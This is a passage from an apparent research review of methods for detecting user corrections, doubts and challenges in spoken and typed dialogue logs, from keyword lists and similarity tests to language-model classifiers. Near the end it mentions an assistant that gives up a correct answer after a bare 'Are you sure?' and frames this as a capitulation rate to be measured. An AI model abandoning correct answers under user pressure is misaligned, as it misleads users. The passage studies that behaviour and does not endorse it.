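A detector that never flagged anything would have been wrong on 28.99% of turns. One that flagged every turn after a rejection would have been wrong on 25.70%, mostly because it would have missed the 544 corrections that did not immediately follow a rejection. The best set of rules was wrong on 15.72%, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 71%. It also flagged about 10% of the turns that weren't corrections. In a log where only 10% of turns were corrections, that false-alarm rate would lower precision to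 44%.

The method worked partly because people speak differently when they correct a machine. Two of the researchers heard exaggerated articulation in 52% of corrections but only 12% of other turns. The recogniser also got some of the content wrong more often in corrections (53%) than in other turns (21%), according to *Labeling Corrections and Aware Sites in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a companion paper on the same calls by Hirschberg, Swerts and Litman.

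### What carries over to typed logs

Typed messages have no pitch or loudness, and they contain no speech recognition errors. Losing the prosody may not matter much, since rules that Litman and colleagues learned without it had an error of 17.01%, which was not significantly worse. But those rules still used the speech recogniser's confidence scores and rejections. None of the reported tests relied only on the words and the order of the turns, so we can't tell from the TOOT results how well the method would work on a typed log.

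Dialogue history does carry over to chatbot logs, and it improved detection. Among the rules without prosody, those that could use earlier turns detected 74% of corrections, while those limited to the current turn detected 56%. One likely reason is that only 311 of the 672 corrections were first attempts to fix an error, and the rest followed a correction that had failed. Shaikh and colleagues saw similar clustering in chatbot logs, where a repair or reformulation was more likely if the user's previous turn had also been one.

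Similarity to the user's earlier turn can also be measured in text. Repetitions, omissions and paraphrases made up 90% of user corrections in the TOOT data. Litman and colleagues used this similarity to label corrections, but none of the features they describe measured it directly. Later researchers built detectors based on it.

### Similarity tests

A similarity test compares a user's message with their previous one and flags the pair if the two are similar enough. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017), a study of customer-service chats that went badly wrong, treats a turn as a rephrase if its similarity to the customer's previous turn is at least 0.8.

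A simple way to measure the similarity of two messages is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. In an example from *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a user asks "when is the delivery gonna be here", gets no answer, and tries "when is my delivery going to get here". The messages share 4 of 11 words, a similarity of 0.36. The user then asks "when will my package arrive", which has a similarity of only 0.18 to the second attempt. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of New Zealand?" score 0.63, higher than either rephrasing, although the user has moved on to another country. The correction "No, it's Sydney" scores zero against the question about Australia because they share no words.

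Researchers can measure similarity of meaning instead. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), on large conversational assistants, describes a Siamese network as a common choice. This passes two sentences through the same neural network and compares the results. It can learn to match "package" with "delivery", but it does not solve the problem of refinements, because a request with one detail changed still means nearly the same thing. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* reports that its measure of dialogue quality had difficulty distinguishing users who were rephrasing a failed request from users who were adding constraints to a successful one.

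How often people repeat themselves when correcting a system also depends on the system. When TOOT asked callers to confirm each detail, 75% of their corrections were repetitions, compared with 37% in two versions that did not explicitly ask for confirmation. A detector that looks for repetition would therefore have found a larger share of corrections in the version that asked, even if callers corrected every version equally often.

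### Word lists and patterns

Another approach is to search for telltale words. Litman and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Kirchhoff in which a classifier did as well on the first half of a turn as on the whole turn, perhaps because people tend to put words such as "no" and "help" at the start.

Hirschberg and colleagues tested how well a bare "no" identifies aware sites, their term for the turns in which a caller first shows that they have noticed an error. Of the 708 aware sites, 162 consisted only of "no" or a variant of it, but so did 122 turns that were not aware sites. A detector that flagged every bare "no" would have had a precision of 57% and a recall of 23%. TOOT often asked yes-or-no questions, so "no" could simply be an answer. It can also be an answer when a chatbot ends its reply by offering to do more.

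Longer patterns are more specific. *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) describes the patterns used in Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford team's entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational chatbots. To catch common complaints such as "that's not what i said", the team wrote regular expressions, search patterns that each match a family of phrases. See and Manning call these patterns high in precision but lower in recall. When a pattern matched, Chirpy was supposed to leave its free-form chat and respond to the complaint. But in 12 of 100 randomly chosen exchanges from that chat, the user had already expressed dissatisfaction that no pattern had caught.

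Keyword lists are still useful for text logs because they take little effort to use and a researcher can see why a turn was flagged. But they miss corrections with no obvious keyword, such as "My textbook says Sydney", and can wrongly flag turns like "No problem, thanks" because they start with "no".

### The Chirpy Cardinal dissatisfaction classifier

To find complaints that the patterns missed, See and Manning built a classifier from examples. One annotator labelled 3,240 user utterances for eight kinds of dissatisfaction. DialoGPT, an early conversational language model that the team had trained further on Chirpy's conversations, then converted each utterance into a list of numbers, with similar utterances getting similar lists. The classifier scored a new utterance in three steps:

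1. If the annotator had already labelled the utterance, it used that label.
2. If a pattern matched, it gave a score of 1.
3. Otherwise it found the most similar labelled utterances and took the share of them that expressed dissatisfaction.

To detect dissatisfaction of any kind, the classifier compared each utterance with its seven nearest neighbours and scored it by the share labelled dissatisfied. If five of the seven had that label, the score was about 0.71. See and Manning used these scores as silver labels, which are produced by a program and treated much like human labels. They estimate that users expressed some dissatisfaction in 11.56% of the 393,841 exchanges in their dataset.

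Accuracy was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The area was 0.787 for dissatisfaction of any kind and 0.828 for requests to stop, but only 0.474 for complaints that the bot had misheard or ignored the user. This last category includes "that's not what i said" and is the closest to a correction. The annotator deliberately collected utterances likely to express dissatisfaction, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary conversation.

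This classifier mostly finds things other than disagreement, such as requests to stop, which were the most common type at 3.68% of utterances. Complaints about being misheard made up 0.24%, and no category covers a user who says that a fact is wrong. The classifier also uses only the user's words, so "no" gets the same score whether it rejects a claim or answers a question.

Users can also disagree without being dissatisfied. When See and Manning checked 100 of the bot's replies, they found errors in 53, but the user expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only 8 of those. Some users helped the bot instead of complaining. One corrected its misunderstanding by explaining that to clean a room, "you pick things up and put them away".

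See and Manning then used the silver labels to train a second model to predict dissatisfaction before the user replied. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with human labels. This model is no use for labelling a log because its input doesn't include the user's reply, which is the turn to be labelled.

### Repair tags for a typed chatbot

Alloatti, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *A Tag-based Methodology for the Detection of User Repair Strategies*, worked with typed messages, from Italian conversations with a chatbot that answers questions about electronic invoices. The paper appeared after ChatGPT, but its classifiers are of the older kind, small networks that learn from hand-labelled messages. The researchers defined seven ways in which users respond to a breakdown:

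- ending the conversation
- asking for a human
- insulting the chatbot
- giving a negative answer, such as "That's wrong"
- repeating or rephrasing the request
- changing the subject
- following up on a specific part of the chatbot's last message.

Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.80 on a sample of 944 messages. In the full set of 7,585 messages, they tagged 3,943 (52%) as repairs. This share may be high partly because the dataset included only longer sessions. About 68% of the repairs were repetitions or rephrasings. Only 133 were negative answers, less than 2% of all messages.

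Alloatti and colleagues merged the tags into broad classes for the classifiers. Their best combination detected repairs of any kind with a precision of 79% and a recall of 66%. Negative answers shared a class with insults, requests for a human and attempts to end the chat. Precision for that class was 58% and recall was 55%. Because the class includes both "That's wrong" and "Exit", these figures don't show how well the classifier found disputes.

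The follow-up tag is the closest to a challenge turn because it covers messages that contradict something the chatbot has just said, though it also covers further questions, such as "Ok but what about the old ones?" Alloatti and colleagues left it out of their repair classes because it was the only tag whose meaning depended on the chatbot's answer. Their figures show that these messages went into the "no misunderstanding" class, since its 53.83% share of all messages is exactly the 3,642 untagged messages plus the 441 follow-ups. The classifiers therefore learned to label messages that contradicted the chatbot as "no misunderstanding."

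The researchers also examined 111 messages on which the classifier and the annotators disagreed, and found a plausible explanation for 39. In 20 of these, the classifier had apparently mistaken a word shared by neighbouring messages for a rephrased request. In another 8, it had misjudged a message that began with a negation, as many disputes do.

### Reply length and sentiment

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used even simpler signals to improve Meta's BlenderBot chatbot. They had 3.1 million of its messages and no human labels. In separate experiments, they counted a message as good if the user replied at all, if the reply had at least 5 or at least 20 words, or if it had at least 5 words and a suitable tone, such as joy. They then trained classifiers to predict each signal from the conversation up to and including the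 bot's message.

The classifiers predicted the length or mood of the next reply with 60% to 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These figures don't measure how well the classifiers detect disagreement. Pang and colleagues call the signals coarse proxies and point out that a long reply could be a tirade against the bot. Short replies are ambiguous too. All six replies to the Canberra answer in the opening example have fewer than five words, including "And New Zealand?", which isn't a challenge.

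Sentiment classifiers have a different weakness, in that they tend not to distinguish feelings about the conversation from feelings about anything else. See and Manning decided against using sentiment for Chirpy for this reason. A user who says that their cat threw up on the couch is unhappy, but not with the chatbot. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* adds up scores for emotions such as anger and sadness, which has the same drawback if the aim is to find disagreement.

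All of these methods can miss a polite challenge. "Interesting, I was taught that it's Sydney" is seven words long and friendly, contains no obvious keyword, and has little in common with the user's question. A detector has to compare it with the assistant's answer to recognise it as a challenge. Misra and Walker trained a classifier to detect disagreement, but in online forums. Don-Yehiya and colleagues later gave a language model the whole dialogue and written definitions of their feedback categories.

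## How accurately do language models find challenge turns?

A language model can compare a user's message with the answer it responds to, which a word list cannot do. But on real logs, researchers have mostly tested how well models find feedback or repairs, and both categories include much besides challenges. In the most recent test, about nine in ten of the turns a model flagged were flagged correctly. The share of challenges that models miss is far less certain, and older tests on feedback suggest it could be more than half.

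### Extracting passages from a whole conversation

In their 2024 work, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a model an entire conversation and have it copy out the passages that contain feedback. The procedure has four steps:

1. They discard conversations with only one user message, since these cannot contain feedback.
2. They write a prompt that defines the five feedback categories, with a sample phrase for each, and add the conversation.
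3. The model returns each passage with its category in JSON, a text format that programs can read. If it finds none, it returns "No Feedback".
4. A script checks that the category is one of the five and that the passage occurs word for word in a user message. It throws away anything that fails.

The last check removes invented quotations and passages copied from the assistant. It doesn't remove passages from the user's opening request, which can't be feedback either, but a script could easily exclude them.

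The researchers used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, in a compressed form that fit their hardware. It took about ten seconds per conversation on one graphics card, so the 334,319 conversations in their full run would take one card about 39 days.

In the hand-labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the annotator marked 101 passages. Mixtral flagged 134, of which 58 were correct, so its precision was 43% and its recall 58%, with margins of about five and six percentage points. When the category also had to be right, only 38 passages counted, and precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. Mixtral never used the category "make aware without correction" on this test, so a researcher who relied on its labels to count disputes would have found none of the 13 that the annotator marked.

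A second human annotator would have done better than the model. If about a third of follow-ups contain feedback, the kappa of 0.65 between the two annotators means that each would agree with about 77% of the other's marks. But the scoring rule was strict. It counted a passage from the model as correct only if it lay inside a passage the annotator had marked and was at least half as long. If the annotator marked "No, it's Sydney" and the model copied that together with the user's next sentence, the rule counted both a miss and a false alarm. A researcher who only needs to know which turns are challenges could ignore such errors.

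The instructions for Mixtral and for the annotators also gave different examples of a request for clarification. Mixtral's example was "Are you sure?", while the annotators' examples included "Can you provide a code solution for this?" Some of the measured errors may therefore come from this difference in instructions rather than from how the model interpreted the conversation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt, and none of them helped:

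- Without categories, and with a request for any sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages. Not one matched the hand labels, and many were the user's original requests.
- With only two categories, rephrasing and praise, half of the passages labelled as praise were correct. For rephrasing, 43% of passages matched but only 17% also had the right category, because the model invented categories such as "Asking for Assistance".
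- When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave more than 96% of the passages a 5, so the ratings could not separate good labels from bad ones.

The first result suggests that simply asking a model whether the user seems unhappy is unreliable, at least with a model of that generation. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend expected a stronger or uncompressed model to extract feedback more accurately.

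### Labelling every user turn

Liu and colleagues also give the model the whole conversation, but have it label every user turn after the first. In the first design, the model could leave out a turn because it classified it as harmless or because it missed the turn. Here the model has to label a turn "no feedback" explicitly.

Their prompt presents each category as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user repeats or rephrases their concern, with examples of both answers. It ends with four complete conversations and the correct output for each. They ran this prompt and the older extraction prompt on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared the results in two tests. One test used whole conversations in which people had labelled every later turn. The other used short excerpts consisting of a user message, the assistant's reply and the user's next message, which always contained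 feedback.

The percentages in their appendix fit the counts below.

| Prompt and test | Turns with feedback | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, excerpts | 107 | 48 | 9 | 84.2% | 44.9% |
| New prompt, excerpts | 107 | 74 | 0 | 100% | 69.2% |
| Old prompt, whole conversations | 211 | 57 | 18 | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| New prompt, whole conversations | 184 | 66 | 42 | 61.1% | 35.9% |

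The perfect precision on excerpts is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy, because a false alarm was practically impossible. Under the new prompt, the model labels user messages only from the second onwards, and in an excerpt the second message always contains feedback. Recall may also be overstated. An annotator had already noticed all of these turns while reading the conversations, which favours obvious feedback over subtle feedback. The model also had only one reply and one reaction to consider, whereas in a log it must work through a long exchange.

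False alarms can't be measured on excerpts that all end in a challenge. Suppose a detector finds 69% of challenges and wrongly flags 20% of other turns. Its precision on those excerpts is 100%. In a log where 10% of follow-ups are challenges, it would produce 69 correct flags and 180 false alarms per 1,000 follow-ups, a precision of 28%.

The test on whole conversations is closer to real use, but the model's precision there was lower than random flagging would give, with both the new and old prompts. In the test of the new prompt, 184 of 274 turns (67%) contained feedback, so random flagging would have had a precision of about 67%, compared with the model's 61.1%. The model flagged 36% of the turns with feedback and 47% of those without. In the test of the old prompt, 84% of turns contained feedback, and the model's precision was 76.0%.

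The scoring itself may be wrong. Both prompts should have been tested on the same turns, yet the number of turns with feedback is 211 for one and 184 for the other, and the annotators had marked 271. The accuracies are also inconsistent. With the new prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right on 41.6% of turns when choosing between feedback and no feedback, and on 49.0% when choosing among all six labels. A turn with the correct one of six labels must also have the correct yes-or-no answer, so the six-label accuracy could not be higher if both figures covered the same turns.

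Liu and colleagues also scored the labels as positive, negative or neutral. Negative feedback excludes praise but is still broader than challenges. The new prompt found 58.2% of the negative feedback, with a precision of 29.9%. The precision and recall figures for the three labels imply that only about a quarter of turns contained any feedback, which again contradicts the other test. On this scoring, the detector was slightly better than random flagging. The new prompt did find more of the feedback in the excerpts, where both prompts were tested on the same 107 turns, but neither set of whole-conversation figures reliably estimates accuracy on a log.

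### Annotating grounding acts

Shaikh and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that describes their grounding acts and includes some labelled examples. The model labels the assistant's messages as well as the user's. They tested it on their 108 hand-labelled messages and report its accuracy as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The average F1 over the seven acts in the test, called macro F1, was 0.75. F1 was 0.74 for repairs, 0.78 for reformulations and 0.67 for clarifications.

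The test set contained only 10 repairs, so a few different predictions would noticeably change the F1 of 0.74. That score could mean that the model found 7 of the 10 repairs and raised 2 false alarms, or that it found all 10 and raised 7 false alarms. A researcher would count 9 repairs in the first case, close to the true 10, and 17 in the second. F1 alone doesn't show which case occurred, so anyone counting challenges needs precision and recall separately.

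A third of the test conversations came from MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. The published scores don't separate these conversations from the chatbot logs, or user messages from assistant messages. The repair category also mainly covers misunderstandings, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model would recognise a challenge to an answer, such as "No, it's Sydney".

### Tests with newer models

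The detectors above run on models from 2023 and 2024. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs come from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly from several chatbots. The model sees the answer, the next message and some recent context, and chooses one of four labels:

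- Challenging means that the user contests the answer, points out an error or proposes an alternative.
- Checking means that the user asks for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a competing answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- Accepting means that the user carries on without visibly doing either.
- Not qualifying covers everything else, including exchanges in which the assistant made no claim that could be checked.

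The first label roughly covers disputes and corrections, and the second covers doubts but also neutral requests for a source. Together, they match challenge turns better than any of the feedback schemes do.

To measure precision, one person reviewed 200 turns the model had labelled as challenging and 200 it had labelled as checking. The reviewer agreed with 92% of the challenging labels and 89% of the checking labels. These figures are far higher than Mixtral's 43%, but the tasks differ and Biswas and Lin had no second reviewer, so part of the gap could come from broader categories or a lenient reviewer. Sampling alone gives each figure a margin of error of about four percentage points.

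The review covered only turns that the model had flagged, so it doesn't measure recall. The two labels together cover about 106,000 turns, which leaves about 383,000 unflagged. If 90% of the flags are right, the model found about 95,000 real cases. Its recall would then be 89% if 3% of the unflagged turns were also challenges or checks (about 11,500 missed), or 71% if 10% were (about 38,000 missed). Estimating the actual recall would require reading a random sample of the unflagged turns.

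In WildChat, the two labels together account for about 17% of all follow-ups. That is close to the shares that *WildReward* reported for negative feedback and Shaikh and colleagues reported for repairs, but similar totals don't show that the individual labels are correct.

Other recent work tries to recognise whether the user was satisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared what users wrote in English conversations with the users' own reports of dissatisfaction, which applied to 17.8% of cases. Random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.178, and the best models exceeded this by up to 15 percentage points, reaching at most about 0.33. See and Manning's older classifier reached 0.787, but its labels came from an annotator who read the messages and could mark only the dissatisfaction that users put into words. Many dissatisfied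 users apparently write nothing that shows it. A satisfaction score is therefore a poor substitute for a challenge detector, and the low score of 0.33 doesn't mean that written challenges are equally hard to find.

Of these tests, only Biswas and Lin's comes close to isolating challenge turns, and it lacks a figure for recall.

### Choosing what the model sees and returns

A detector usually needs only the chatbot's last answer and the user's new message, but it needs more of the conversation when the user returns to something from several turns earlier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such cases but treat all feedback as a response to the latest reply.

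Showing a model more context for each turn increases how much it has to read. In a conversation with ten exchanges of equal length, a model that labels the nine later turns one at a time, seeing everything before each of them, reads 45 exchanges in total. Showing it only the latest exchange before each turn reduces this to nine. Labeling all the turns in one pass requires reading only ten, but the model can then see how the assistant reacted to each message, which may influence the label.

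The number of labels allowed per message affects a breakdown by type more than a total count. A method that extracts passages can record both praise and a correction from one message. Biswas and Lin allow one label per message, with challenging taking priority over checking, and checking over accepting. Under this rule, "Thanks, but the date is wrong" and "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney" are both labelled as challenging. The second message is therefore left out of the count of checks but is still included in the overall count.

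Adding examples to the prompt may help or hurt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that examples confused Mixtral, probably because it had trouble separating one long conversation from the next. Liu and colleagues had better results using examples with GPT-4o-mini, but their new prompt also reworded the categories and required a label for every turn, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the examples.

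A larger model isn't always worth the money. On part of their data, Shaikh and colleagues got nearly identical results from GPT-4o and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found during development that Mixtral did better than GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B-Chat. These models are now old, so a researcher would have to repeat the comparisons with current models on a gold set.

The instructions can also shift the balance between precision and recall. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents (programs that write and edit code for a user), uses the small model Qwen3.5-9B to find pushback. Its prompt includes an instruction to lean towards pushback when a message contains phrases such as "I said" or "you missed". This should catch more corrections but also produce more false alarms. The category is also broad. Its examples of a correction include "on second thought,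 skip the tests", which is a refinement because the user has changed their mind and the agent made no error.

The *SWE-chat* detector also uses a setting that makes the model's output partly random, so it could label the same message differently on a second run. Biswas and Lin used deterministic output, which makes their labels easier to reproduce but no more likely to be correct.

### Filtering before classifying

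With 1.6 million follow-ups in WildChat alone, a common way to save money is to run a cheap filter first and send only the turns that pass to a language model. The filter could be a word list or a small classifier. A challenge then has to get through both stages, so

overall recall = recall of the filter × recall of the model on the challenges that pass

Suppose a log has 100,000 follow-ups, of which 10,000 are challenges. The filter passes 80% of the challenges and 10% of the other follow-ups, so the model receives 8,000 challenges and 9,000 other follow-ups. The model then flags 90% of those challenges and 5% of the others.

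| | Turns the model reads | Challenges found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 90% |
| Filter, then model | 17,000 | 7,200 | 450 | 94% | 72% |

The filter cuts the model's work by 83% and raises precision. But no model could lift recall above 80%, because the filter removes the other 2,000 challenges. A list containing only a bare "no" would be much worse if its recall matched the 23% it had on the TOOT telephone calls. The challenges lost by a word list would also be mostly indirect, so the remaining sample would make users' disagreement look blunter than it is.

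The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to mistake any non-challenge for a challenge. But non-challenges that pass a filter contain the same telltale words as challenges, so the model may misclassify more than 5% of them. Precision would then rise less than the table shows.

Annotation shortcuts can also filter a gold set unintentionally. To save time, Don-Yehiya and colleagues let annotators read only the user's messages at first and turn to the full conversation when something looked like feedback. An annotator who did this could miss a challenge that is recognisable only next to the assistant's answer. If a detector then found that challenge, the detection would be counted as a false alarm.

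Don-Yehiya and colleagues again used two stages in their 2026 study, but with a language model at each. Qwen3-30B extracted the feedback, the researchers removed the praise, and Gemini-3-Flash decided whether each remaining item would apply to every user who asked the same question. Gemini kept 47.9% of the items. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. The review tested only the second stage, so it doesn't estimate how much feedback the first stage missed.

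This second stage would remove the request to make the pasta recipe vegan, as intended. It might also remove "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", since another user with the same request could well want Python. A researcher who counts challenges would need a different question, such as whether the user implies that the assistant made an error.

### Fine-tuning a small classifier

Instead of prompting a model, researchers can fine-tune a small one, training it further on labelled turns until it can assign the labels itself. They need several thousand examples, which people or a larger model can label. The small model then needs so little compute that researchers can run it on every turn without a filter. It also gives each turn a score, so researchers can choose the threshold for flagging a turn. Mixtral's ratings of its own confidence were useless for setting such a threshold.

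None of the language-model studies above fine-tuned a model to detect challenges, but Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned one for a related task. They used GPT-4o-mini's labels to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to predict from a user's message what kind of grounding act the user's next message would contain, without seeing the assistant's reply. The fine-tuned model scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4o-mini with examples in its prompt scored 0.51. Detection should be much easier because the detector can read the message it has to label, so the 0.61 doesn't show how well a fine-tuned detector would work.

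A small model trained on a larger model's labels also learns the larger model's mistakes. If GPT-4o-mini regularly labels questions like "And New Zealand?" as challenges, a small model trained on its labels will probably do the same. Researchers therefore have to test the small model against labels from people, because a test against GPT-4o-mini's labels would only measure how closely the two models match.

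Rare categories cause another difficulty. Shaikh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each act because their model would otherwise always have predicted the most common one. A detector trained in this way on half challenges and half other turns produces scores that are too high for a real log. If the turns are otherwise similar, the scores can be converted with

odds in the log = odds from the model × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

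where *p* is the prevalence of challenges in the log and the odds are the probability of a challenge divided by the probability of no challenge. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With a prevalence of 10%, the odds in the log are 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, which is a probability of only 31%. A researcher who kept the usual threshold of 50% on the unconverted scores would flag this turn, although it is more likely not to be a challenge.

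## How can disagreement be found when it is indirect or sarcastic?

Some users reject an answer without using words of disagreement, and those words can also appear in turns that reject nothing. "My textbook says Sydney" doesn't contain "no" or "wrong", and "Great, another invented fact" opens with praise. The tests of language models described above give one accuracy figure for a whole category of turns, so they don't show how often models miss indirect challenges. Linguists have worked out what a listener must infer to recognise an indirect rejection. Researchers can use that account to write a detector's instructions or to check a gold set for gaps.

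### Eight kinds of rejection

The linguist Laurence Horn described four kinds of rejection, and Marilyn Walker added four more after studying advice-giving conversations on a talk show. *Topic Independent Identification of Agreement and Disagreement in Social Media Dialogue* (Misra and Walker, 2017) lists all eight. The table gives an invented chatbot example of each. Except where noted, the assistant has just said Canberra is the capital of Australia.

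| Kind | The user's reply | What a detector has to infer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "Canberra is not the capital" | The user negates the assistant's statement | Dispute |
| Logical contradiction | "The capital is on the coast" | Canberra is inland, so the two statements can't both be true | Dispute |
| Implicit denial | "Canberra doesn't have a subway", after advice about subway fares there | The advice assumed that a subway exists | Dispute |
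| Refusal | "No, leave it out", after an offer to add a map | "No" turns down the offer | Not a challenge |
| Implicature rejection | "Well, it's certainly a city" | The user accepts less than the assistant said, and so may not accept the rest | Doubt |
| Denying belief transfer | "I'm not so sure of that" | "That" means the answer, which the user doesn't yet believe | Doubt |
| Inconsistent past belief | "But I thought it was Sydney" | The user still gives weight to the earlier belief | Correction, made tentatively |
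| Citing contradictory authority | "My textbook says Sydney" | The user offers the textbook as evidence against the answer | Correction, made indirectly |

A detector could find the first three kinds by checking whether the user's message is consistent with the assistant's answer and with what the answer assumes. For a plain denial, it needs only the two sentences, but for "The capital is on the coast" it also needs Canberra's location. This check fails on an implicature rejection because the user's reply, that Canberra is a city, follows from the answer that it is the capital. The reply is a rejection only because the user could have accepted the whole statement but accepted only part of it.

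Walker explains the last three kinds with two rules about what people normally believe. In the first, *A* says *p* to *B*, and *B* comes to believe it:

Say(*A*, *B*, *p*) → Bel(*B*, *p*)

In the second, someone who believes *p* at one time, *t*₀, still believes it at a later time, *t*₁:

Bel(*B*, *p*, *t*₀) → Bel(*B*, *p*, *t*₁)

Both rules are defaults that something in the conversation can override. Under the first rule, a user who reads the assistant's answer comes to believe that the capital is Canberra. The reply "I'm not so sure of that" directly blocks this conclusion. With "But I thought it was Sydney", the two rules conflict, because the first implies that the user now believes it's Canberra and the second that they still believe it's Sydney. With "My textbook says Sydney", the first rule leads to conflicting conclusions because it applies to both the assistant's answer and the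 textbook.

Detecting such a conflict doesn't establish which belief the user now holds. "Oh, I thought it was Sydney" differs from the example in the table by one word, but the user has probably accepted the answer. A user who cites a textbook may also be undecided between two sources, in which case "doubt" would be a better label than "correction". Annotators need examples of both readings in their guidelines, or they will probably disagree on how to label these turns.

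Based on the first rule, researchers could ask a language model whether the user appears, after this message, to accept what the assistant said. A user who writes "And New Zealand?" has apparently accepted Canberra and moved on, while one who writes "Well, it's certainly a city" apparently has not. Researchers would have to test the question's wording on a gold set, because users often leave no evidence either way.

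Misra and Walker found two further patterns in online debates. Some people attacked the other person instead of the claim, similar to the challenges to a model's competence that Alnasser and colleagues wrote. Others restated a claim as a hypothesis, as a chatbot user might by writing "If Canberra is the capital, why is Sydney so much bigger?"

### Cue phrases in forum arguments

Misra and Walker tested whether a program could recognise disagreement from cues that aren't tied to a topic, using posts from the debating site 4forums.com. Five to seven people had rated each reply's agreement with the previous post on a scale from −5 to 5, and the researchers dropped replies with an average between −1 and 1. They generalised phrases found in 920 replies about evolution, half agreeing and half disagreeing, so that "how can you", for example, became a pattern that also covered "how can we" and "how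 can they". They then trained classifiers on the evolution replies and tested them on 1,757 replies about other topics, such as abortion and gun control, again split almost evenly.

The best classifier using all the cues was right on 66.0% of replies, compared with 59.8% for the same type of classifier trained on single words and 50% for guessing. The most informative single words included "geologist" and "creationist", which do not help identify disagreement about gun control.

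Misra and Walker also tested each group of cues alone.

| Cues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question marks and exclamation marks | 65.3% |
| Cue words, such as "oh", "well" and "because" | 62.5% |
| Phrases of agreement | 54.4% |
| Length of the reply | 53.6% |
| Positive and negative words | 53.4% |
| Phrases of denial, such as "I don't see" | 52.0% |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" and "my view" | 50.4% |
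| All of the above | 66.0% |

The list of more than 300 denial phrases did little better than guessing, probably because each phrase occurs in few posts. Punctuation alone did almost as well as all the features together, but this is unlikely to hold for chatbot logs. In an argument between people, a question mark often expresses disbelief, whereas chatbot users ask questions mainly because they want answers. A detector that relied on question marks would flag the follow-up question "And New Zealand?" and miss the challenge "My textbook says Sydney".

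The even split between agreement and disagreement also makes the 66% result hard to apply to other data. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 66% of disagreements and 66% of other replies. Misra and Walker estimate that 80% to 90% of replies in these debates disagree. If 85% do, the classifier's precision would be 92%, but in a chatbot log where 10% of follow-ups are challenges, it would be 18%.

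Two other choices the researchers made affect the result. They dropped replies with middling ratings, on which the raters were divided or saw little agreement or disagreement, and indirect rejections may have been common among these. They also gave the classifiers only the reply, though the raters had seen the previous post too. Misra and Walker cite earlier work suggesting that context helps, but did not test this. Their experiment shows that some cues to disagreement work across topics, but that a classifier relying on them misses a lot of disagreement when it isn't given the post being answered.

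### Politeness and doubt

Misra and Walker expected hedges to help identify disagreement because of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory. Rejecting a person's statement threatens that person's "face", roughly the respect they want from others. Speakers therefore tend to soften a rejection by hedging it or giving reasons, which also makes it longer. Asking a question softens it too, because the other person can find the mistake and withdraw the claim without being told it was wrong. A polite user might write "Isn't the capital Sydney?" or "Could you double-check that?"

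The forum results didn't support the prediction about hedges. With hedges as the only cue, the classifier was right 50.4% of the time, and removing them from the full set of cues raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 66.5%. People in a heated debate may care little about saving each other's face. They may also hedge when they agree, and the researchers' list included common words such as "actually" and "rather", which have other uses. Chatbot users may see no need to be tactful with a program, but many ask about subjects they don't know well and may hedge because they are unsure.

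That uncertainty makes "Are you sure?" difficult to label. One user types it because the answer looks wrong. Another has no opinion about the answer but is about to hand in an assignment and wants confirmation. The wording is the same, so a detector has to rely on other evidence:

- The user may add something to the question. "Are you sure? I always heard Sydney" gives a competing answer, while "Are you sure? I have to submit this tonight" gives a reason for wanting confirmation.
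- The assistant may have invited the question by hedging its own answer, for example by saying that the capital is probably Canberra.
- The user's next message may show what they meant. If the assistant confirms its answer and the user replies "Great, thanks", they may only have wanted confirmation, although a doubtful user could also have been persuaded.

Many conversations contain none of this evidence. The ambiguity matters most for measuring how often users disagree with a chatbot. It matters less for judging the assistant's reply, because the user has given no reason to change a correct answer, whether or not they disagree with it. An assistant that switches from Canberra to Sydney after a bare "Are you sure?" has made the same mistake either way. A study could therefore count every bare "Are you sure?" as a doubt when calculating its capitulation rate, and report separately how many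 there were.

### Labels that separate challenging from neutral questions

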